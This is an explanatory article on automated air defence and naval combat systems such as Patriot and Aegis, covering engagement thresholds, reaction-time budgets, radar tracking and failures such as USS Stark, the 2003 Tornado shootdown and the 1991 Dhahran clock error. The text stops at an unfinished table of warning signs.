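# Military AI in contested, time-critical operations: air defence and naval combat systems

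## What air defence systems do and why they are automated

An air defence system finds aircraft, drones and missiles that approach a place or a ship, and shoots down the ones its operators judge hostile. Most of the public record on how heavily automated air defence systems behave concerns two American systems, Patriot and Aegis. Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system, which began development in the 1960s. Aegis is the US Navy's system, built into cruisers and destroyers. Both have been in service since the 1980s, and both can go from detecting a target to launching a missile at it without a human pressing the fire button.

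Both are also in heavy use. In the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American and partner forces intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to congressional testimony reported in TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. The US Army alone stopped over 1,200 of these threats. Attacks continued after a ceasefire in April, and by late July the American stock of Patriot missiles had shrunk by about 65%, according to a think tank's estimate reported in ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026).

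### The parts of Patriot and Aegis

A Patriot battery, the system's basic unit, has a radar, a control station and a set of launchers. The radar is a phased array, a flat panel of many small antennas that steers its beam electronically. Because the panel doesn't have to turn, the radar can search the sky and track many objects almost simultaneously. Computers in the control station process the radar's readings, and a small crew watches the results on displays and commands the launchers. The launchers hold interceptors, which are missiles used to destroy incoming missiles, drones or aircraft.

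Aegis performs the same functions on a ship. Its crew works in the combat information centre, the room that houses the ship's sensor displays and weapon controls, and its main interceptor is the Standard Missile. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the two systems function by function and find their technical capabilities very similar. The services staff them differently, however. On an Aegis ship, several qualified officers and sailors help identify a single object, and they can do so manually even when the system is set to do it automatically.

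Data links join these units to each other and to radar aircraft, so a crew can follow an object that its own radar has not yet found. The links mostly carry tracks. A track is the system's running estimate of one object's position, speed and course, built from repeated sensor readings. All the tracks and their attached identities make up the air picture.

### One missile, from detection to the result

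Suppose a ballistic missile is heading for an airfield that a Patriot battery guards. The radar picks up a faint echo. A single echo means little because weather and other clutter also return radar energy, and the computer has to filter those returns out. (Aegis crews can turn on a rule that removes tracks from the display when they match preset criteria for false ones.) If echoes keep arriving where a moving object should be, the computer opens a track, corrects it with each new reading, and projects the path forward. Because a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, the computer can soon estimate roughly where it will land, and the crew learns whether it threatens anything worth defending.

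The next step is to identify the tracked object as friendly, unknown or hostile, using its location and speed, any electronic signals it gives off, and its response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio question that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. A correct answer can confirm that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing answer does not prove that it is hostile, because the equipment may be broken, switched off or absent.

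The next step is engagement, which covers both the decision to fire and the firing itself. The computer ranks the hostile tracks by urgency. In semi-automatic mode, a human must then order each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any track that meets preset criteria unless a human stops it.

Before launch, the computer calculates a point ahead of the missile for the interceptor to fly towards. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the battery sends corrections by radio during the flight as the radar refines the track, and in the last stretch the interceptor's own radar follows the missile. The ground radar then checks whether the missile is still flying. If it is, and time remains, the battery can fire again. Crews often fire more than one interceptor from the start, because any single one may miss. A rule called the shot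 doctrine sets how many to fire and whether to check the result before firing more.

The most obvious reason to automate these steps is that most of them are arithmetic on fast-changing numbers. The interceptor and target approach each other so fast that the delay added by a human operator lowers the chance of a hit. US Army guidance from 2002, which Kahn and colleagues cite, made automatic engagement Patriot's default and noted how little time a crew has once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. The crew's role is to prevent mistaken engagements.

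An air defence crew can err by shooting down a friendly aircraft or an airliner, or by letting a real attack through. Elementary decision theory shows how to weigh these errors. Let *p* be the probability that a track is an attacker, *M* the harm if the defence lets an attacker through, and *W* the harm of destroying an innocent aircraft. If the interceptor is certain to work and there is no time to learn more, firing does less expected harm than holding fire when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*). A commander who thinks a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed attack should want to be more than 90% sure before firing. Crews do not work this out by hand, and *M* changes from track to track, since a drone heading for empty desert threatens far less harm than a ballistic missile heading for a barracks. But any preset firing criterion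 contains some such threshold, whether or not its writers put a number on it. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and reducing both requires better information or more time to gather it.

### Written rules and learned components

Whether these systems count as artificial intelligence depends on the definition. Their software sorts radar returns, assigns identities and selects targets, which people once did by judgement. In that broad sense, Patriot and Aegis have been AI weapons for about forty years. A narrower definition, now common, covers only software that learns its behaviour from data. The core of Patriot and Aegis does not meet it, because engineers wrote the rules by hand. An April 2026 paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, uses a journalist's description of that core as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes".

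In the Aegis system, the crew can activate doctrine statements, which are preset rules for handling tracks that meet stated conditions. A hypothetical statement might label a track hostile if it enters a certain area above a certain speed and gives no IFF reply. Other statements can make the system send IFF queries, assign identities, alert the crew to a threat or, in the most permissive case, launch a missile. The same input always gives the same output, and after an accident engineers can trace which rule the system applied and why.

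A machine-learning component, whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by engineers, leaves no such trail. Such components are recent additions to military systems, and they are attractive because they can sort through far larger and messier data than hand-written rules can. ARI worries about how they will perform when conditions differ from the training data. A model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly over Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, and it may assign its wrong answers as much confidence as its right ones.

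The logic of hand-written rules can be traced, but this helps more with explaining accidents than with preventing them. A rule can be easy to understand and still fail in a situation its writers did not anticipate. In 2003, the Patriot system's hand-written rules misclassified two allied aircraft as missiles, and three people were killed.

The question of how much to delegate to software predates machine learning and applies whether or not a system uses it. A blanket answer is hardest to give in air defence. ARI wants Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement, but its proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems.

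### How the setting differs from cars and airliners

Civilian engineers have struggled with some of the same problems. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot and Aegis with Tesla's driver assistance and the cockpits of Airbus and Boeing. They find automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than the evidence warrants, among Tesla drivers, airline pilots and Patriot crews. The Navy, by contrast, trains Aegis crews to put human judgement ahead of the system's, and that preference has also led to deaths. The comparison holds up well for human behaviour but not for the environment in which the systems operate.

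In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver died. That failure was accidental, but an attacker studies an air defence system and looks for whatever it handles badly. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Iran was mixing attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles while American interceptors ran short. A retired Jordanian general told CBS News, in *Iran is evading U.S. defenses to kill and wound American soldiers*, that Iran was "developing techniques and capacities" against US forces. An enemy can also jam the sensors, feed them false signals or blow them up. In November Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that they had launched six drones at an American air-defence radar, as The Irish Times reported in *Bahrain intercepts Iranian aerial attacks as Tehran says it attacked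 US base* (2026). The claim comes from one side, but the choice of target makes sense because a battery can do very little without its radar.

Most of what flies near an air defence battery is not hostile. According to a Pentagon advisory board's count cited by Brookings, Patriot batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A system that mislabelled just one in a thousand of those flights as hostile would have raised 41 false alarms, more than four for every real attack, and a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong most of the time. Civilian airliners add to the traffic where the airspace remains open.

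Data from real combat are also scarce. The US road safety regulator examined nearly a thousand crashes when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, but air defence crews can go years between attacks, and exercises include only situations the organisers thought of. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute quoted by Brookings, argues that battlefields will always vary more than the samples developers use to build and verify autonomous systems. The Iran war has now supplied data on thousands of real interceptions, far more than engineers had before, but they all involve one enemy, which kept changing its methods.

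Air defence systems differ from cars and airliners mainly in having no safe state to fall back on. A car in trouble can slow down and stop. Tesla's 2023 software update could suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored its warnings, which was sensible because the car can be driven without it. Airbus builds hard limits into its flight controls that keep the aircraft within speeds and manoeuvres known to be safe. Handing control back to a human can still fail. In 2009 ice on an Air France jet led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Even so, the aircraft's designers had a safe condition to aim for, whereas switching off an air defence system when a missile is on its way may get people killed.

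Larry Lewis, a defence analyst whose work Brookings discusses, proposes that machines hold fire and wait for a better look, even though the enemy may destroy them in the meantime. This is good advice for an unmanned vehicle. It might also suit some of the shots a battery fires in its own defence, if the crew were somewhere else. It does little for a battery guarding a city, or for a warship with a crew on board, because waiting also puts people at risk.

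### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. Stark was not an Aegis ship, but it carried radar, Standard Missiles, launchers for chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar) and a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can find and shoot incoming missiles by itself. The crew fired no weapons and launched no chaff. The formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp and publicly released in redacted form, reconstructs the attack almost minute by minute (U.S. Navy, 2018).

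Stark's crew knew about the Mirage well before it attacked, so surprise does not explain the ship's failure to defend itself. A radar aircraft had been sending the Mirage's position over a data link for about an hour, and Stark's captain had told the officer in charge of the combat information centre to watch the Mirage closely. Stark's own radar found it at 20:58. At 21:03, with the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked permission to radio a standard warning. The officer answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the Mirage turned towards the ship, and nobody in the room noticed. It fired its first missile at 21:07. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon and reported it as a surface contact. The ship sent its first radio warnings at 21:08, about when the Mirage fired its second missile, and the first missile struck at 21:09.

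| Part of the defence | State during the attack |
|---|---|
| Automatic detector and tracker for the air search radar | Out of order |
| Weapons control officer's console | Empty until after the Mirage turned to attack |
| Phalanx gun | On stand-by throughout; its operator had left the room |
| Chaff launchers | Armed only in the last moments |
| Fire-control radar | Locked on to the aircraft in the minute of impact |

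Stark's crew had the authority to act, because the rules of engagement told commanders that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack. But the crew did not expect one. In an account from May 1988, the U.S. Naval Institute notes that Iraq was practically an ally, that its aircraft flew over American ships every day, and that commanders in the Gulf worried about a rash shot at a friendly aircraft. The operator of the ship's electronic warning receiver had silenced its missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. In terms of the threshold described earlier, the crew had put *p* near zero and did not revise it when the Mirage turned.

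Sharp concluded that the combat system could have defended Stark "if properly employed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The Naval Institute is more guarded about the Phalanx. It says the gun might have stopped both missiles on automatic, but only if the ship had also turned, since they came in near the edge of the gun's field of fire. The gun also had an intermittent wiring fault. Automatic mode would have removed the need for someone to give the order in the last two minutes, but someone would still have had to select that mode, turn the ship and keep the gun in repair.

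Three days earlier, another Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When the aircraft was 39 miles away, the ship's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship so that its weapons could aim at the aircraft, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards Coontz, and the crew did not have to fire.

Kahn and colleagues list the attack on Stark among the pressures on the crew of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in the Gulf the following year, killing nearly 300 people.

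## Working out how much time there is to decide

USS Stark's crew knew about the Iraqi fighter for roughly an hour, but the first hit came only about two minutes after the fighter launched its first missile. Engineers and commanders plan for that shorter period with a time budget. This is the time from first detecting the weapon to the last moment an interceptor can still succeed, divided among the steps that must happen in between. The budget depends mainly on the weapon's speed and its distance when radar first detects it.

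### The radar horizon

Against a low-flying missile, the curve of the earth usually sets the detection distance. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a missile just above the sea stays below the horizon until it is close. From a height *h* above a sphere of radius *R*, the horizon is about √(2*Rh*) away. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the earth's radius as a third larger than its true 6,371 km, a standard correction explained by the engineering site RF Essentials. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, the expression becomes 4.12√*h*. The antenna and the missile each have a horizon, and the radar can detect the missile once the two meet, so the distances add:

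*d* ≈ 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

Here *d* is the detection distance in kilometres, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. An antenna at a height of 30 m can detect a missile flying at 100 m from about 64 km away, but a missile flying at 5 m from only about 32 km. Quadrupling the antenna's height only doubles the antenna's contribution to *d*.

A radar aircraft at 9,000 m has a line of sight to the same 5 m target from about 400 km, which is one reason to link ships to aircraft. But the formula covers only geometry. According to a radar handbook reproduced by RF Cafe, most aircraft radars lack the power to detect small objects at such ranges. Ducting, in which layers of air trap radar waves and carry them past the horizon, can extend the range, according to the same handbook, but a crew cannot count on it.

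### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented and rounded. A ship's radar antenna stands 15 m above the sea, and a missile approaches at a height of 5 m. The formula gives a detection distance of about 25 km. At 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, the missile reaches the ship about 84 seconds after detection.

The missile keeps coming while the crew decides. Let *D* be the detection distance, *v* the missile's speed, *u* the interceptor's average speed and *t* the time from detection to launch. At launch the missile is *D* − *vt* away, and the two close on each other at *u* + *v*. They meet at a distance from the ship of

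*x* = *u*(*D* − *vt*) / (*u* + *v*)

With an interceptor averaging 800 m/s, a 20-second decision gives an intercept near 14 km, and a 50-second decision gives one near 7 km. Both decision times are plausible for the same ship, depending on who identifies the track:

| Step | Crew identifies the track | Computer identifies the track |
|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms the track | 6 s | 6 s |
| Identification and report to the captain | 31 s | 1 s |
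| Captain's decision | 10 s | 10 s |
| Launch | 3 s | 3 s |
| Total | 50 s | 20 s |

If the missile flies at 900 m/s instead, it arrives in 28 seconds, while the crew in the first column is still identifying it. The 20-second sequence still allows an intercept, but only about 3 km from the ship. Each second of delay now brings the intercept about 420 m closer, compared with 220 m for the slower missile. If the system fired without waiting for the captain, the intercept would happen 7 to 8 km from the ship.

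### How delay removes the second shot

An interceptor can miss, so the crew also needs time to see the result and try again. Suppose an interceptor cannot stop anything closer than 2 km, seeing the result and launching again takes 10 seconds, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of a hit. The crew's time runs out when the missile crosses the 2 km line, which is 77 seconds after detection at 300 m/s and 26 seconds after detection at 900 m/s. The last useful launch is 2.5 seconds before that, because the interceptor needs time to reach the missile.

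| Missile speed | Detection to first launch | First intercept | Attempts possible | Chance the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 20 s | 14 km | 3 | 3% |
| 300 m/s | 50 s | 7 km | 2 | 9% |
| 300 m/s | 60 s | 5 km | 1 | 30% |
| 900 m/s | 20 s | 3 km | 1 | 30% |

The harm from delay therefore increases in steps. Going from 50 to 60 seconds moves the first intercept by only about 2 km, but it more than triples the chance that the missile gets through. The figures in the last column are also too favourable to the defence, because they assume that each miss is independent. Whatever made the first interceptor miss, such as a sharp turn by the missile, may well make the next one miss too.

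Even if the crew launched an interceptor the instant they detected the 900 m/s missile, they would not have time to spend 10 seconds checking whether it had hit and then try again. They would have to fire two interceptors together, losing the chance to save the second if the first succeeded.

### Ballistic missiles and drones

In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel with drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. *Iran's Missile Attack Against Israel* (Krzyzaniak, 2024) gives flight times of more than seven hours for the drones, at a cruising speed of about 180 km/h, at least an hour and a half for the cruise missiles, and less than 15 minutes for the ballistic missiles. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Missile Assault on Israel* gives up to nine hours for drones, about two hours for cruise missiles and 12 minutes for newer ballistic missiles.

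People can take part in every step of the response to a single slow drone. Even if no one reports it earlier, a drone flying at 100 m comes into view of the example ship's radar at about 57 km, and at 180 km/h it takes another 19 minutes to arrive. A small drone may not show up on radar that far out, but the crew would normally still have minutes, which is enough time to compare sensor readings, call air traffic control, ask a headquarters or send a fighter to look.

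When a long-range ballistic missile is launched, satellites can detect the heat, which gives staff several minutes to warn people, estimate the target area and choose which battery will fire. The battery has less time. If its radar detects the missile 150 km away and the missile travels at 2 km per second (again, invented numbers), the crew has 75 seconds. The computer has to track the missile and calculate the intercept point. A person can check that the track makes sense and that no friendly aircraft is nearby, then approve or veto the shot.

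When the launch site is close, a missile's whole flight may last only a minute or two. The anti-ship ballistic missiles that Yemen's Houthi militia fired at ships travel at about five times the speed of sound. In a CBS broadcast from February 2024, transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, Commander Justin Smith, captain of the destroyer USS Mason, said that his ship could see one coming from one to two minutes out, which left him 9 to 15 seconds to decide. The Palestine Chronicle quotes Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, then the US deputy commander in the region, as saying that about 75 seconds pass between launch and impact. The radar, the rest of the crew and the interceptor's flight take up the rest of that time.

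The same broadcast describes another American destroyer that used its last-resort gun on a cruise missile a mile away. At 300 m/s, a missile covers a mile in a little over five seconds. A person might be able to veto firing in that time, but the useful human decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic beforehand.

If the human hesitates, a system in semi-automatic mode holds fire because it needs approval, while one in automatic mode shoots because no one has vetoed it. The less time there is to decide, the more often that default determines the outcome.

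### The argument from speed to automation

Many people conclude from numbers like these that the machine must decide alone, and American policy partly accepts this argument. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to review most weapons that can select and attack targets themselves, both before development and before use. It waives that review for systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but only if an operator supervises the system and it fires at objects, not people. In June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

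The argument is strong for fast missiles. In the example, a crew that insisted on identifying a 900 m/s missile by hand would never fire. Slower missiles pose the same problem in a saturation attack, in which more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle. If several 300 m/s missiles cross the horizon together and the captain approves each shot separately, taking 10 seconds each time, the first interceptor leaves at 20 seconds and another follows every 10 seconds. Launches after about 75 seconds are too late to be useful, so the ship can fire six interceptors. It cannot fire at a seventh missile in time, even if it has interceptors left. If the missiles fly at 900 m/s, the captain has time to approve only one shot.

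An attacker can also time slow weapons to arrive with fast ones. Krzyzaniak finds that Iran appears to have staggered its launches in April 2024 so that the drones and missiles arrived at about the same time. Defenders can reduce the number they face at once by shooting down the slow weapons while they are still far off, and Israel reported that it and its partners stopped 99% of the weapons before they reached the country. A captain can also approve fire against a whole group of tracks with one order, which keeps a human decision but means the captain no longer looks at each track.

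Faster software shortens only some of the steps. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes a search for AI that can reduce the confusion of missile defence. Such tools could shorten identification, but they would not extend the radar horizon or make the interceptor fly faster.

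People can also make some of the decision before an attack begins. An article in War on the Rocks argues that humans exercise judgement over such weapons mainly by authorising force before a weapon is deployed, and that talk of a human "in the loop" implies a constant oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. This describes the last-resort gun well. Early warning can make these advance decisions better informed. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez, who commanded the American carrier group in the Red Sea, told CBS that a Houthi attack often came 5 or 10 minutes after the ships detected a surveillance drone. In that time, a crew can man consoles, check where friendly aircraft are and agree on what to shoot. But nobody can judge a particular track before it appears, and the argument from speed is weakest where the crew has time to look at that track again.

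One of the two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. The system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and it seemed to be flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The crew had no way to know this, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. Still, they had several times as long as the Red Sea captains get, and they had been trained to engage early.

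The threshold from the previous section can be extended to show when waiting is worth the risk. As before, *p* is the probability of an attacker, *M* the harm of a missed attack and *W* the harm of a wrong shot. Let *r* be the chance that the extra seconds would reveal an innocent aircraft as innocent, and let *L* be the amount by which waiting raises an attacker's chance of getting through. If every shot at an innocent aircraft hits, waiting does less expected harm than firing when

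(1 − *p*) × *r* × *W* > *p* × *L* × *M*

If the crew loses no attempts by waiting, *L* is close to zero and they should almost always wait. If they lose the second of two attempts, *L* is 0.21 in the example, because the missile's chance of getting through rises from 9% to 30%. A commander who is 95% sure that the track is hostile, and who thinks a wrong shot is nine times as bad as a missed attack, should still wait if *r* is above about 44%. Crews can't work out *r* in the moment, but planners can estimate it beforehand, for instance by checking how aircraft look on radar as they descend towards a nearby base, as the Tornado was.

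Crews also have to judge correctly how much time they have. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual on what to do when a contact gives no IFF reply. The manual tells crews to get as many aircraft as possible to the contact, but if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Under that rule, a crew that underestimates how much time it has will fire at an aircraft it had time to check.

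Having time to ask for information helps a crew only if they can reach someone who has it. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to the wider air picture. The British inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set if they had had a better view of the surrounding airspace.

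## Keeping the air picture accurate under attack

The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a better view of the airspace, but a data link would have provided one only if its tracks were accurate. An error at any stage of building a track can put an object in the wrong place, show it twice or leave it off the display.

### From radar readings to a track

A radar reading, or plot, gives an object's position at a single moment. The computer connects plots into a track by predicting where the object will be at the next reading, accepting an echo only if it falls within a window (called a gate) around that position, and then correcting its estimate.

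Suppose an object is 50,000 m away and closing at 300 m/s, and the radar takes a reading every second. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The computer predicts a distance of 49,700 m and opens a gate reaching 150 m to either side. An echo arrives from 49,640 m, which is 60 m closer than predicted. The object may have sped up, or the reading may be slightly off, so the computer goes only part of the way towards the new reading:

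new position = predicted position + *a* × (reading − predicted position)

With *a* set to 0.5, the new estimate is 49,670 m. The computer adjusts the speed in the same way with a smaller weight. If that weight is 0.2, the closing speed rises to 312 m/s and the next prediction is 49,358 m. A smaller *a* gives a smoother track, because each measurement error moves it less, but the track lags further behind a turning target.

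The size of the gate involves a similar compromise. A turning missile can escape a gate that is too small, while one that is too large lets in clutter. Suppose a stray echo lands in the gate on 5% of readings. Doubling the gate's length, width and height makes it eight times as large and raises that share to about a third. Once the computer accepts a stray echo, its next prediction is wrong, and the real object's echo may fall outside the gate.

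Stray echoes can also start tracks. To prevent this, the computer can require several matching echoes before it displays a track. If 10,000 stray echoes an hour start tentative tracks, and each track has a 5% chance of a match at every later reading, requiring two further matches still lets through 25 false tracks an hour. Requiring a third match cuts that to about one an hour but uses another second of the time budget.

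*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls false targets on Patriot displays "ghosting". It found that the simulators used to train crews did not include them. In 2003, false tracks contributed to Patriot's shootdowns of allied aircraft.

Jamming can hide an object's echoes for seconds at a time. The computer can continue the track on prediction alone, but it has to widen the gate, the area around the predicted position where it will accept a new echo. An object that can accelerate at 30 m/s², about three times gravity, may be 60 m from its predicted position after 2 seconds and 1.5 km away after 10. Decoys return real echoes, so the computer may track them perfectly, and the crew then has to find the dangerous objects among more tracks.

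### Merging reports from several sensors

A second radar can fill gaps and improve accuracy. If one radar has a typical error of 100 m and another 200 m, a properly weighted average of the two has a typical error of about 89 m, provided the errors are independent. If the second unit's report partly repeats a track it received from the first over the data link, the computer counts the same evidence twice.

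Before averaging two reports, the computer must determine whether they describe the same object. If one radar's bearing is off by half a degree, an aircraft 100 km away appears about 870 m to the side of its true position. If the report also arrives 4 seconds late without a correct time stamp, an aircraft flying at 250 m/s will have moved 1 km in the meantime. A computer that matches only reports less than 1 km apart may then show one aircraft as two, perhaps with a friendly IFF reply attached to only one of the tracks. Raising the limit to 2 km removes many duplicates, but the track of a missile passing close to a friendly aircraft might then merge with the aircraft's track and take on its friendly identity.

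The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed how well air defence systems shared and matched their tracks in Iraq in 2003, when about 60 Patriot units operated alongside radar aircraft and Aegis ships. It found that people tended to assume this happened routinely, when the links and the matching ability were "simply not there". A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and even its connection to its own battalion headquarters was sometimes weak.

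A dropped data link can be hard to notice. Depending on the software, tracks from other units may disappear, freeze or continue along their last known course, and a crew may mistake an old position for a current one. A data link failed on the cruiser USS Gettysburg before the ship shot down an American fighter in 2024.

### Dhahran, 25 February 1991

Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 American soldiers and wounded 97 people, and Patriot batteries launched no interceptors at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. Six Patriot batteries protected the area's airfields and ports. The one guarding the air base, Alpha Battery, had been running for more than 100 hours.

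*Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, traced the failure at Dhahran to the battery's software. Patriot's radar first searched its whole beam. When it found an object that resembled a Scud, the computer calculated an area to check next, called a gate, and processed only the echoes inside it. An echo there confirmed that the object was a Scud. At Dhahran the gate was in the wrong place, so the battery could not track the Scud and did not fire.

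The error came from the clock, which counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short. The stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error grew to

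3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the gate:

| Hours since restart | Clock error | Shift of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

The distances in the table imply a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere in the report, the final shift would be about 575 m. Both this shift and the final one in the table are far more than the system could tolerate. Patriot lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which the table lists as 137 m after about 20 hours.

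Rounding alone should not have caused this. The prediction depends on the time between two radar readings, and if both clock times are too small by the same one part in a million, their difference is almost exactly right. For readings a second apart, the gate would have moved by less than 2 mm. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (July 1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel wrote that programmers adapting Patriot to fast ballistic missiles had added a more accurate time conversion, but only in some of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted a time containing the old error from a time without it, and the errors no longer cancelled. Skeel does not name a source, but his account matches GAO's figures and fills a gap in GAO's explanation. If he is right, leaving the old conversion everywhere would have been safer than replacing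 it in some places.

The Army knew about the drift two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots and found that the gate shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, received this finding on 11 February. American commanders had chosen not to use such recorders because they feared causing a shutdown. The office confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But it did not work out that the system would fail after 20 hours, when the shift would reach 50%, although this needed only a simple proportion.

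On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. Officials presumed that no one would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

Patriot's designers expected a battery in Europe to face Soviet aircraft and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions to protect bases and cities from missiles that could arrive at any hour, so crews had good reason to leave them running. *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, blames a "considerable disconnect" between Army users and contractors.

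Crews could have avoided the problem by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every 8 hours would have taken Alpha Battery out of action for at most 18 minutes in 100 hours, but its crew had no instructions to do so.

### Iran's attacks on sensors and communications in 2026

In the 2026 war, Iran attacked the equipment that supplies the air picture. Reo, Magdy and Toropin (2026) traced the damage in *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings*, using satellite images and interviews with regional officials. They found that Iran concentrated on early-warning systems and aircraft hangars before turning to other buildings. In the first two days, it destroyed enclosures protecting American radars in Kuwait and Bahrain and hit portable radars in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The radar in Jordan was reportedly destroyed. Each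 radar of that type costs about half a billion dollars, and the Army had only 13.

*US and allied radar sites in the Middle East struck* (Beaule, Charalambous and Inal, 2026) reports that at least 10 radar sites had been hit by mid-March. Radars are hard to protect because they must send and receive radio waves, so an army cannot bury them in concrete. Iran also struck satellite communications, and on 27 March it damaged an E-3 radar aircraft on the ground in Saudi Arabia (Scanlon, 2026).

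Losing an early-warning radar can leave a battery less time to respond, even when its own radar works. The battery uses early warning to decide where to search, and without it may detect a missile later. In the earlier ballistic missile example, a battery that detected the missile at 150 km had 75 seconds. Detecting it at 110 km would leave 55 seconds. The Israeli analyst Ron Ben-Yishai judged in Ynetnews that damage to a large American radar in Qatar had left the batteries protecting Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia less time to detect missiles.

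The effect on interceptions is harder to measure. Beaule and colleagues calculated from official figures that about 5% of the weapons fired at the United Arab Emirates got through its defences until 9 March, and 25% on 10 March. The Emirates then stopped publishing complete data. Two radars there had suffered visible damage on the first day of the war, but a one-day jump more than a week later is weak evidence that this damage let more weapons through. William Alberque, a former NATO arms control official, told Beaule and colleagues that losing one such radar leaves the defence only "partially blinded" because commanders can combine readings from others.

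The defenders did this with the sensors they had left. Ben-Yishai reported that radars on Aegis destroyers filled in for the Qatar radar while crews waited for spare parts from the United States. Australia sent an E-7 radar aircraft in early March, according to the Elrom Center. The United States also moved Patriot systems from Europe and the Indo-Pacific, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves Missile Defenses to Middle East*.

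Replacing the radar in Jordan was more difficult. Stars and Stripes (2026) cites an official as saying the United States was rushing to replace it. The Washington Post reported in March that parts of a THAAD system, which intercepts ballistic missiles at high altitude, were on their way from South Korea. In April the American commander in South Korea told senators that no THAAD system had moved, according to Reuters (2026).

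Commanders also spread their forces out, often to new bases, to make them less vulnerable, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Officials told Reo and colleagues that many assets, including air defence systems, had left the Gulf altogether. Dispersal makes it harder to destroy many sensors at once, but the air picture then depends more on communications, which Iran was also attacking.

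### Recognising a bad picture and responding to it

A destroyed radar is at least an obvious loss. Alpha Battery's fault was more dangerous because the equipment seemed to be working. Several faults do leave signs on the display, which follow from the way computers build and merge tracks:

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
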